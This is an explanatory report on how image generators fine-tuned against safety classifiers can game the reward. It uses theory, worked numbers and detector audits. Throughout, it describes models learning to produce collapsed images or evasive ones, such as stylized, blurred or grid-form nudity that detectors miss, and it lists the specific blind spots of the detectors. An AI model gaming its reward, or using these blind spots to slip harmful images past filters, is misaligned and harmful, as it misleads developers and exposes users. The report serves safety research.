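# How image generators can game a safety classifier used as a training reward

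## What it means to game a safety classifier

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, so the models can also produce nudity, violence and other content that their operators do not want to show anyone. One remedy is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that changes how a finished model behaves. An automatic classifier, called a detector, scores each generated picture for nudity or some other harm, and the fine-tuning pushes that score down. The training signal, which rises as the harm score falls, is called a safety reward.

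The harm score approximates the judgement that people would make about the picture, and the two can differ. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward's designers wanted to measure. Under a safety reward, the pictures may lose their harmful content along with everything else of value, or they may keep the harmful content in a form that the detector misses. "Gaming" does not imply intent on the model's part, because fine-tuning adjusts the network's parameters towards higher scores, and a harmful picture that the detector misses scores as well as a harmless one.

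### From noise to picture, and from score to weights

Most of this research uses diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise. In the original training, developers add random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy image and its caption. Generation starts from pure noise, $x_T$. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, $x_t$, and the program removes part of it to produce a slightly cleaner image, $x_{t-1}$. The last step produces the finished picture, $x_0$. In the common variant, each step is partly random, because the network supplies the centre of a bell curve and the program draws the next image from that curve. The same prompt $c$ can therefore lead to many different pictures, and the model's weights $\theta$ determine the probability of each step, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$.

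Fine-tuning on a reward works on those probabilities. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, call their procedure denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO, and tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model, with 50 denoising steps per picture. In each round the current model generates a batch of 256 pictures, and the program records all the steps that led to them. A reward function $r$ gives every finished picture a number; half-finished ones get none. The program compares each number with the running average for the same prompt. It then shifts the weights so that steps leading to above-average pictures become more probable, and steps leading to below-average ones less so. The next round starts from the changed model. In symbols, the procedure climbs the expected reward $J$ by following

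$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big].$$

The logarithmic term gives the change of weights that would make a step more likely, and the reward sets how strongly to apply that change. The only feedback on each picture is one number, so the update for a high-scoring picture is the same whether clothing or blur produced the score. The approach is still in use. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) discusses DDPO alongside a newer related method, group relative policy optimization, which scores each picture against others that the model made for the same prompt.

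A generator can be trained faster when the reward function is differentiable, meaning that one can compute how a small change in each pixel would alter the score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, pass this information back through the denoising steps to update the generator's weights. With a score for aesthetic quality as the reward, their method was more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning of Black and colleagues. Many detectors are neural networks, so the method can also be used with safety rewards.

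A recent safety reward shows how little such a signal may contain. In *ForceForget* (2026), the model generates pictures for a handful of general prompts such as "nudity" and "erotic". An image classifier returns one score for its class "Neutral" and one for its class "Porn", and the reward is

$$r_{\text{safe}}=\alpha\,s_{\text{neutral}}+\beta\,s_{\text{porn}},$$

with $\alpha$ positive and $\beta$ negative. The prompt does not occur in this formula, so a picture that ignores the prompt loses nothing by it.

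### What the detectors take in and put out

NudeNet, an open-source program, detects body parts in an image and returns a label, a score and a bounding rectangle for each. The labels distinguish exposed parts from covered ones. The example on the project's page, *NudeNet*, lists an exposed belly with a score of about 0.80 and a face with a score of about 0.79. Turning this list into a reward requires deciding which entries count and how much. *ShieldDiff* (Han, Mohamed and Li, 2024) weighted each class by how much nudity it reveals. For evaluation, it counted an image as unsafe if NudeNet found at least one class from its unsafe list. NudeNet also includes a yes-or-no classifier, which is a separate network. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested that network in its comparison of image safety classifiers, so its results may not hold for the body-part detector.

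Q16 covers violence, hate and self-harm as well as sex. It uses CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs to turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting text have similar embeddings. Q16 compares an image's embedding with two reference embeddings, one for "morally positive" and one for "morally negative", and returns the label whose embedding is closer. Qu and colleagues report that Q16's developers started with the embeddings of two ordinary sentences and adjusted them using 2,941 pictures from a database of morally charged images.

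The Stable Diffusion safety checker also uses CLIP. According to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, it is meant to identify NSFW ("not safe for work") images. The checker compares a generated image's embedding with those of a fixed list of sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex", and blocks the image if its embedding is too close to any of them. Qu and colleagues count 20 such concepts, while Han and colleagues count 17.

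A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Qu and colleagues asked three of these models whether images were safe or unsafe, then needed another language model to sort the sometimes lengthy replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. Using a model's answer as a reward similarly requires converting it into a number. Black and colleagues had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each generated picture, and rewarded the generator according to how closely the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the fine-tuned generator began to write something like that number into the picture, which is an easily visible case of reward hacking on a harmless task. One example has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

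Most evaluations report two other measures alongside the detectors. The CLIP score is the similarity between the embeddings of a picture and a text, normally the prompt, and a higher score means a better match. The FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, measures how different a set of generated pictures is from a reference set. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector, and the FID compares the average and spread of the vectors in the two sets. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. Because the FID applies to sets and not to single pictures, it can show that a model's output as a whole has drifted, but it can't identify which pictures went wrong.

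### One prompt, three outcomes

An image generator might often produce a nude for the prompt "an artist's model posing in a studio". If the detector's harm score for this prompt drops to almost zero after fine-tuning on a safety reward, the generator could now be producing any of three quite different kinds of picture.

A safe substitute is an image that answers a risky prompt with content people also judge harmless. For example, the sitter may now wear a robe, with the easel and the studio window still in place. Developers hope for this result, and researchers have reported it. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a generator using feedback from an NSFW classifier. Given the prompt "swimsuit", the model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits before fine-tuning and drew the garments laid flat afterwards. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) describes a change from explicit pictures to fully clothed ones that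 still fit the prompt, complete by training step 600. In both cases, the evidence is the researchers' description of sample pictures from their own model.

The picture may instead have turned into a brown smear, a patch of wood grain or a mountain lake. A collapsed image scores as safe because it is blurred, structureless or unrelated to the prompt, with no harmful content left to recognize. In an extreme case, Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, and their generator ended up producing only noise. Safety methods that don't use a detector as a reward can have similar results. Han and colleagues tested SalUn, which makes a model unlearn a concept, on sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to draw inappropriate pictures. NudeNet found nothing unsafe in any of the results, but the pictures had nothing to do with the prompts and closely resembled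 what the original model draws for "a photo of a person wearing clothes". The side measures were also worse. On the I2P prompts the CLIP score was 19.07, against 27.28 for the original model, and on ordinary captions the FID rose from 19.6 to 38.2. The SalUn pictures also show that collapsed images and safe substitutes differ only in degree. A picture of a dressed person is harmless, but it counts as a failure here because so little of the prompt survives.

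A generator can also still draw a nude, but with loose brushwork, blur, an odd crop or a half-abstract style that keeps the detector from finding a body part, while a person can easily recognize it. An image that scores as safe although people still recognize harmful content in it is called an evasive image. For harm detectors, this outcome is mostly an inference, but Clark and colleagues produced a close parallel with animals. They rewarded a generator when a standard image classifier labelled its pictures "cat", while the prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse. The animals mostly kept their shapes and took on cat-like textures, though drawing an actual cat would presumably have earned the reward as well. Their experiment was intended to fool the classifier and a safety reward is not, but both train the generator on a classifier's score for the finished picture.

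| Outcome | Harm score from the detector | CLIP score against the prompt | Judgement of a human viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe substitute | Low | Middling: studio and sitter match, the nudity is gone | Harmless, and answers the prompt |
| Collapsed image | Low | Usually low | Harmless, and useless |
| Evasive image | Low | Middling to high: the content still matches | Harmful content is still recognizable |

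The table's entries are expectations based on the definitions and on how the measures work, not measurements. The detector's column has the same entry in all three rows, so the detector alone cannot distinguish the outcomes. The CLIP score helps identify collapse but is of little use against evasion, because an evasive image may match a risky prompt better than a safe substitute does. Han and colleagues treat a lower CLIP score as better on sexual prompts and a higher one as better on ordinary captions. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) uses the score on benign prompts, where its meaning is clearer, but a good score there does not show what the model draws when the prompt is risky. The CLIP score can also be gamed when it is used as a reward. When Clark and colleagues trained on it directly, the score rose, but after many steps the quality of the images fell.

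The last column of the table is less clear-cut than it looks. Three annotators labelled 12,932 images for Qu and colleagues and reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They put 2,786 images in neither the safe nor the unsafe group, mainly noise such as blurry pictures. Reasonable viewers will disagree about how much blur turns an evasive image into a collapsed one.

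### Why evasion is worse than collapse

Users notice collapse quickly because the pictures are bad. Evasion can go unnoticed because people use the same few detectors for several purposes. Qu and colleagues point out that researchers use Q16 and NudeNet to measure how safe a generator is, and that Stable Diffusion's output filter is a classifier that blocks pictures before the user sees them. If a developer uses one detector for the reward, the safety test and the filter, a model that produces evasive images passes the test, its pictures pass the filter, and users see the harmful content. The complete system may even be worse than it was before fine-tuning, when the filter blocked the generator's explicit pictures.

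Clark and colleagues expect developers to combine three safeguards: refusing risky prompts, steering the generator towards safe pictures, and removing bad pictures afterwards. Combining them adds protection only to the extent that they fail on different pictures. A held-out detector, one not used in training, is therefore a better test than the detector used for the reward. Different detectors may still make the same errors, though, because they can share components. Q16, the Stable Diffusion safety checker, LLaVA and the CLIP score all use CLIP to process images.

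### Two things that resemble gaming

A user who tries to get past a filter searches for wording that produces what the developer wanted to suppress, without changing the model's weights. Qu and colleagues cite an estimate that generators produce unsafe content with a probability of 16% to 51% when malicious users try to mislead them. Gaming of the safety reward happens earlier, during training, and needs no malicious user. Afterward, an ordinary prompt can produce an image that evades the classifier, even if the user did not seek one. Resistance to tricky prompts is therefore separate from resistance to reward gaming. Han and colleagues prefer a reward based on the image rather than the text because double meanings and similar words cannot mislead it, but such a reward still depends on what the detector can detect in the image.

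Some generators are trained to blur images deliberately. SafeGen, for instance, trains a generator to replace sexual content with a mosaic, and a person can look at the pictures to check whether the mosaic hides enough. When a generator is trained with a safety reward instead, nobody has specified blur, so if it appears, the most likely reason is that blurred pictures scored better. A person still has to look at them to find out whether the harmful content is gone.

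## Why optimization finds the detector's mistakes

A detector that misjudges a few pictures in a hundred can still be a useful filter, but it has to meet a higher standard as a training reward. Fine-tuning makes pictures with a low harm score more common, and some of those pictures score low by mistake. We can use theory to work out when this is possible and, under simple assumptions, how large the effect is.

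### What makes a reward hackable

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two reward functions, usually the one that people care about and the one that serves as its stand-in during training. A policy, in their terms, is a rule for acting. For an image generator, the policy is the model with its current weights, which determine how probable each picture is. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ under the first reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average under the second. The two functions are hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

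$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the first average and lowers the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, meaning that raising one average can never lower the other.

Detectors meet this condition easily. For example, one generator might answer a certain prompt only with stylized nudes, which the detector scores 0.10 for harm. A second might draw harmless pictures, scored 0.05, four times out of five and a plain nude, scored 0.95, the fifth time, for an average of 0.23. A safety reward ranks the first generator higher, although all of its pictures are harmful and only a fifth of the second generator's are.

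Skalse and colleagues also prove that hackability is very hard to avoid. If the available policies fill a continuous region, where one can adjust every probability slightly in any direction, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. Considering only policies that already score well does not help. If people sort pictures only into harmful and harmless, an unhackable detector would have to give every harmful picture the same score and every harmless picture the same lower score.

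Imperfect but unhackable rewards exist when the list of policies is finite. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any of three equally important rooms but earns a reward for only two of them, and no choice that raises its reward makes the house dirtier. Fine-tuning changes probabilities gradually instead of choosing from a finite list, so this exception offers little reassurance. But the theorem also assumes a finite environment, and a neural network can't represent every possible mixture of pictures, so for real generators the theorem is better treated as a warning than as a proof.

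A model trained on a hackable reward may not hack it. Skalse and colleagues stress this and cite experiments by Pan and others in which training on deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. To tell whether a particular generator will hack its reward, we need to know which pictures it draws and how the detector scores them.

### Where training with a penalty ends up

Developers often add a cost that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original, which serves as the reference model. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that the reference model draws picture $x$ for some fixed prompt, and $p(x)$ the probability after fine-tuning. The KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, measures how far the second distribution has moved from the first:

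$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective for language models trained on human feedback: the average reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty. For a safety reward, the detector's harm score $s(x)$ enters with a minus sign:

$$J(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\,s(x)-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

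The best possible $p$ follows in two steps. First, move the score inside the logarithm:

$$J(p)=-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{-s(x)/\beta}}.$$

The denominators do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, $Z=\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)e^{-s(x)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution,

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{-s(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

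and turns the objective into $J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $p$ and $p^*$ are identical, so $p^*$ is the optimum. Fine-tuning, if it gets that far, multiplies the old probability of each picture by a factor that shrinks as the harm score grows. A small $\beta$ means a weak penalty and a strong effect of the score.

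Human judgement appears nowhere in this formula. Two pictures with the same score keep the relative frequency they had before fine-tuning, even if one is harmless and the other is not. Wang and colleagues call such a group an equivalence class, and see it as the result of compressing a complicated judgement into a single number. For two pictures $a$ and $b$ with different scores, the ratio of probabilities becomes

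$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(s(b)-s(a))/\beta}.$$

Training only approximates this result, partly because nobody can sum over all possible pictures. When Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty, they computed it from the squared difference between the old and new models' noise estimates at the last denoising step.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. On one prompt, 90% of the reference model's pictures are plainly explicit, 4% are safe substitutes, and 6% are explicit pictures in a style the detector mostly misses. The penalty has weight $\beta=0.1$.

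| Kind of picture | Share before | Harm score $s$ | Share before × $e^{-s/0.1}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly explicit | 90% | 0.95 | 0.00007 | 0.15% |
| Safe substitute | 4% | 0.05 | 0.02426 | 52% |
| Stylized explicit (evasive) | 6% | 0.10 | 0.02207 | 48% |

If the detector flags every picture with a score above 0.5, the flagged share falls from 90% to 0.15%. The share that is actually harmful, which includes the stylized pictures, falls only from 96% to 48%. A developer who looks only at the flagged share will wrongly conclude that the problem has gone.

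Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires that the training reward correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, here the reference model, and that optimizing the training reward leave the true reward lower than it was at the start. The invented example meets the first condition, with a correlation of about 0.64 between the detector's scores and the harmfulness of the pictures. It doesn't meet the second if the true reward is the share of harmless pictures, because fine-tuning raised that share. This report uses the term more broadly and includes the example, because the measured improvement is far larger than the real one.

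Suppose the developer also uses the detector as an output filter. Before fine-tuning, six harmful pictures in every 100 generated get past it. Afterwards, about 48 do. This is still not reward hacking under the test of Laidlaw and colleagues, even if the true reward depends only on the harm that reaches users. That reward falls, but the test's first requirement is no longer met. The filter blocks the plainly explicit pictures, so all the harm that reaches users from the reference model comes from pictures with low harm scores. The correlation between the scores and this harm is therefore negative, at about −0.74.

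The result also depends on a small difference between two low scores. The fourth column of the next table shows what happens if the detector scores the stylized nudes 0.05 and the safe substitutes 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies every picture the same way in both versions.

| Weight of the penalty, $\beta$ | Flagged share | Harmful share, original scores | Harmful share, low scores swapped |
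|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| 1 | 79% | 91% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 59% | 69% |
| 0.1 | under 0.2% | 48% | 71% |
| 0.05 | near 0 | 36% | 80% |
| 0.02 | near 0 | 11% | 95% |
| 0.01 | near 0 | 1% | over 99% |

With the original scores, weakening the penalty eventually leaves almost only safe substitutes, because the detector scores them slightly lower than the stylized nudes. With the scores swapped, the harmful share first falls to about 70% and then rises above its starting level, while the flagged share stays near zero. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier experiments, where the true reward first rose with the training reward, then suddenly collapsed while the training reward kept rising. A detector's accuracy at its usual threshold is therefore weak evidence of its quality as a reward, which depends on how it ranks the pictures it classifies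 as safe, something a filter never has to do.

The formula also suggests that collapse and evasion occur under different conditions. Since the harm score lies between 0 and 1, fine-tuning at $\beta=0.1$ can raise the frequency of one picture relative to another by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Suppose that the reference model produces a structureless brown smear once in a million attempts and that the detector scores it at exactly 0. In the example with the original scores, smears would then make up 0.002% of the output at $\beta=0.1$. They would take over a third of it only at around $\beta=0.005$. A strong KL penalty is therefore a good defence against collapsed images, which the reference model hardly ever produces, but a poor one against evasive images if the reference model already produces them fairly often.

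### How a reward for prompt match can backfire

Another way to counter collapse is to add a second reward for matching the prompt, which would be low for smears and unrelated landscapes. But if the prompt asks for a nude, this reward favors a nude. *SafeDiffusion-R1* describes this as a fundamental conflict between fidelity to the prompt and safety, because maximizing prompt match on unsafe prompts can push the model towards unsafe pictures.

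Suppose that, in the invented example, both kinds of explicit picture earn 0.30 for prompt match and the safe substitute earns 0.25. Subtracting the harm scores leaves the safe substitute and the stylized nude with the same total, 0.20. The difference in prompt match cancels the small advantage that the detector gave the safe picture, so safe substitutes and stylized nudes return to their original ratio of four to six. At $\beta=0.1$, the evasive share rises from 48% to about 60%. The flagged share is still under 0.2%, so the usual safety figure does not reflect this increase.

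The prompt-match reward favours evasion whenever the evasive picture's advantage in prompt-match score exceeds the safe picture's advantage in detector score. If the safe substitute scored 0.20 instead of 0.25, the evasive share would be about 71%. The effect occurs only with prompts that ask for harmful content. For "a bowl of fruit", matching the prompt does not conflict with avoiding harm, so the extra reward protects against collapse without encouraging evasion.

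### How much of the detector each method exposes

Every training method that uses the same reward and penalty has the same optimum, the one in the formula. The methods differ in how they approach it, particularly in how much information about the detector they use.

Clark and colleagues' DRaFT and the slightly older reward feedback learning (ReFL) use the most information from the detector. Both train the generator on the detector's gradient, which measures how a small change to each colour value in the picture would affect the score. For a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the gradient contains 786,432 numbers. DRaFT calculates it from the finished picture, while ReFL stops at a randomly chosen late step and scores a quick prediction of the finished picture.

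Attackers use the same gradients to make adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small to see that reverse a classifier's output. In principle, a gradient method could therefore train a generator to add an invisible pattern that gets an explicit picture past the classifier, leaving the nude as recognizable as before. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also connects reward hacking to adversarial behaviour.

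Fine-tuning may produce cruder patterns than a direct attack on the classifier, because an attacker can compute a new pattern for every picture, whereas fine-tuning has to find one set of weights that works for many prompts and many samples of starting noise. A KL penalty also discourages patterns that the reference model would almost never draw. The classifier-fooling animals that Clark and colleagues produced had visible cat-like textures, even though their method had full access to the classifier's gradients. In a separate test, they used the fine-tuned weights only for the last part of the denoising. The pictures changed substantially only when these weights were active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps. This suggests that training had changed more than the fine detail added at the end, although it doesn't rule out invisible patterns with another detector.

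Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO learn much less from each picture, because its single score does not show which pixels produced it. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, draws $K$ pictures for one prompt and converts each reward $r_k$ into an advantage,

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{\sigma+\delta},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely.

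Suppose the invented detector scores a group of 16 pictures, of which 14 are plainly explicit, one is safe and one is a stylized nude. With the negative harm score as the reward, the safe picture has an advantage of 2.73, the stylized nude 2.56 and each explicit picture −0.38. The update therefore reinforces the nude, which evades the detector, almost as strongly as the safe picture. Later in training, a group may contain eight safe pictures and eight stylized nudes, with low harm scores that differ by only 0.05. GRPO divides this small difference by a standard deviation that is now also tiny, which gives advantages of about +1 for the safe pictures and −1 for the nudes. If the detector ranked the two kinds the other way round, the update would favour the nudes just as strongly.

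These methods can reinforce only what the current model has drawn. A style that makes up 6% of the output will appear in most groups of 16, so the update soon has an example to reinforce. A precise invisible pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance. Score-only training therefore has to work with pictures that the model already tends to produce, such as painterly, cropped or blurred ones. But each round starts from the model that the previous round changed, so a rare style can become common over many rounds. Clark and colleagues cite a DDPO run for aesthetic quality that scored 50,000 pictures.

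The third approach uses preference pairs. Diffusion-DPO, the version of direct preference optimization for diffusion models, trains on pairs of pictures in which one is marked as better. If a detector marks them, it makes one choice per pair before training begins. Its mistakes can still get into the preference data, because it will mark a stylized nude as better than a plain one. But it never scores the pictures the model produces during training, so training cannot search for mistakes beyond those already in the data. However, *SafeDiffusion-R1* criticizes fixed preference data because they often fail to keep up with unsafe content that emerges as the model changes.

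Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, suspect that access to the reward model's gradients makes reward hacking more likely. They used several methods to train Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. On one set of prompts, ReFL and DRaFT, which use those gradients, reached average ImageReward scores of 1.29 and 0.82, against 0.85 for their own policy-gradient method. Human raters ranked the policy-gradient method first of five, DRaFT third and ReFL fourth, and the ReFL and DRaFT samples included over-detailed pictures with fine-grained noise. These results fit the suspicion but don't establish it, because the policy-gradient method also kept training on the original denoising task to limit over-optimization, which may explain part of the difference.

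Methods that see only scores can also find a reward's mistakes. Black and colleagues used such a method, and their generator learned to write the number of animals into the picture. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewards for aesthetics, human preference and prompt match, and finds that all of them led to unrealistic visual artifacts that scored highly.

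### The number that theory cannot supply

The example assumes that 6% of the reference model's pictures are stylized nudes, and the result depends heavily on that figure. Suppose the model drew them only once in a thousand attempts, with plainly explicit pictures making up the difference. At $\beta=0.1$ and without a reward for prompt match, the evasive share after fine-tuning would be about 1.5% instead of 48%, and nearly everything else would be a safe substitute. Fine-tuning would then be a fairly successful safety measure rather than a serious failure.

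An experiment by Clark and colleagues with an ordinary object detector shows that a generator can earn the reward by removing the targeted content rather than by evading the detector. They used the prompt "a farmer market" and rewarded the generator for lowering the detector's scores for "a person" and "people". Before fine-tuning, most of the pictures had people in the background, and afterwards they contained only vegetables. Gradients from the detector were available during training and could have taught the generator to draw people that the detector missed. Presumably the reference model already produced market stalls without people often enough that this was the easier way to a high reward.

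Only measurement can show whether nudity is more like the farmers' market or the invented example. How often a real generator draws evasive images may vary from prompt to prompt, and estimating it requires people to look at the pictures that the detector passes, including those from the reference model before any fine-tuning. The detector's scores for those pictures also matter, since a difference of 0.05 was enough to reverse the outcome in the example.

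## What the detectors miss

Researchers can look for a detector's blind spots without training a generator. They collect images, have people label them, run the detector on the same images and count the disagreements. This test can show which kinds of image get a low harm score by mistake, but not how often a particular generator produces such images.

### UnsafeBench: photographs and generated pictures

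Qu and colleagues released UnsafeBench in 2024 and published the final version in 2025. They took 11 categories of unsafe content, including sexual, violent, hateful and shocking images, from OpenAI's policy for its image generator DALL·E. They drew search terms from the definitions, used a language model to suggest ten more examples per category, and had 158 terms after checking them by hand. They used these terms to search LAION-5B, which holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures that users made with Stable Diffusion and similar models. The searches returned 5,815 real-world images and 7,117 AI-generated ones.

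Two UnsafeBench researchers independently labelled each picture as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third stepped in where they disagreed. The paper's final version reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70, which counts as substantial agreement. The team then discarded the pictures labelled impossible to judge (13% of the real-world images and 29% of the AI-generated ones), leaving 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures. The discarded pictures included blurry ones, so UnsafeBench offers little evidence about the border between collapsed and evasive images. The safe pictures also came from searches for unsafe content, which makes them harder to classify than everyday pictures.

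The test covered five conventional detectors and three vision-language models, and the team scored each only on the categories that its documentation and training data suggested it could handle. They concluded that Q16 does not cover sexual content, a narrower scope than its label "morally negative" might suggest. The measure is the F1-score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of flagged pictures that people had labelled unsafe, and the recall $R$ is the share of unsafe pictures that the detector flagged. A detector without errors scores 1. These are the results for sexual content:

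| Detector | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector (uses CLIP) | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet (yes-or-no classifier) | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded (uses CLIP) | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The safety checker, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet all did worse on generated pictures than on photographs, and generated pictures are the only kind they would score as part of a safety reward. On violent content, Q16 fell from 0.693 on photographs to 0.612 on generated pictures, and GPT-4V fell from 0.774 to 0.712. But MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated pictures, did better on those than on photographs. Training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because LLaVA also did better on generated pictures without being specialized for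 them.

An F1-score combines missed harmful pictures and false alarms, so a low score does not show how many harmful pictures got through. For hateful images, the team reports the two errors separately. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Both detectors missed 58 of the same hateful pictures, including some that showed well-known neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

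To find out why some detectors did worse on generated pictures, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified pictures by similarity. Nudity in an artistic style and grids of small pictures kept recurring among the unsafe generated pictures that the detectors passed. To test both features, the team took 40 realistic unsafe images, half sexual and half violent, that the detectors had classified correctly. From each they made six versions in an increasingly strong oil-painting style and three as grids of 4, 9 or 16 small pictures. They then removed material whose content the new style had altered, which left 17 originals and 153 versions. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally classified fewer versions correctly as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. The paper gives this result only as a plot, and 17 originals are a small sample for three detectors.

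PerspectiveVision is the team's attempt at a better detector. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench to report whether a picture is unsafe and which category it violates. The user supplies the list of forbidden categories, and the training data included unsafe pictures whose category was not on the list, with "safe" as the correct answer. On AI-generated pictures, PerspectiveVision reached an F1-score of 0.790, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4V and 0.600 for the common pairing of Q16 with NudeNet. Across all six test collections, its lead over GPT-4V was much smaller, at 0.836 to 0.830.

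Much of the gain on generated pictures came from UnsafeBench's held-out test set, where PerspectiveVision scored 0.844 on pictures from the same two sources as its training data. On a separate collection of generated pictures it scored 0.675, still ahead of GPT-4V at 0.577. The scores do not separate paintings and grids from other generated pictures, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning corrected those two failures.

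### Audits from 2026

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three detectors with human labels on 400 generated images. Two annotators labelled the images independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion safety checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, while random guessing would match about half. A classifier from the earlier study *Unsafe Diffusion* matched 73.5%, and a service called Moderation API matched 89.2%. The safety checker's list of sensitive concepts is mostly about sex, so its low score may partly reflect other kinds of harm that it wasn't designed to detect.

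Current generators can also draw diagrams, forms and screens with readable text. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied pictures of this sort that are harmful because of what they enable, such as a forged record or a cartoon poster with dangerous medical advice. They tested five dedicated safety detectors on 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless pictures in the same formats. Given only the picture, the detectors caught between 1.6% (LlavaGuard) and 44% (Shieldstral) of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful pictures and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Llama Guard 4's detection rate rose from 14.6% to 43% when it also received the prompt.

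A general vision-language model with suitable instructions missed far fewer of the same pictures. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% of them when Zhu and colleagues gave it a general safety policy, and 90.8% when they had it check separately for the relevant content, the actual harm, the way the picture supports that harm, and any context that makes the picture harmless. It flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures under either procedure. Most of the pictures therefore contained visible evidence of harm, and the detectors missed many of them because of what the detectors were set up to check for. A reward built on a nudity detector is an extreme case of this limitation, because it penalizes no harm other than nudity.

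### Blur, noise and low resolution

Blur is the most obvious way a generator might evade a detector, but there is little evidence about it. None of the studies discussed here measures how well detectors find nudity as blur increases or resolution falls, or what people can still recognize in such pictures.

The closest measurement comes from *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), which added Gaussian noise (a random change to every pixel) to generated images and recorded NudeNet's average confidence.

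| Strength of the noise, $\sigma$ | NudeNet's confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 |

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* treats these figures as evidence of a robust detector, since confidence falls sharply only under heavy noise. That is reasonable for a filter with a threshold somewhat below 0.5, but smaller differences matter when the score is used as a reward. If a developer used this confidence as the harm score, with the KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$, the optimum would favour a picture scored 0.68 over one scored 0.77 by a factor of $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5. For a picture scored 0.25, the factor would be about 180. The effect on the output would still depend on how often the reference model draws noisy pictures. The experiment also has no human comparison, so it does not show when people stop recognizing the content.

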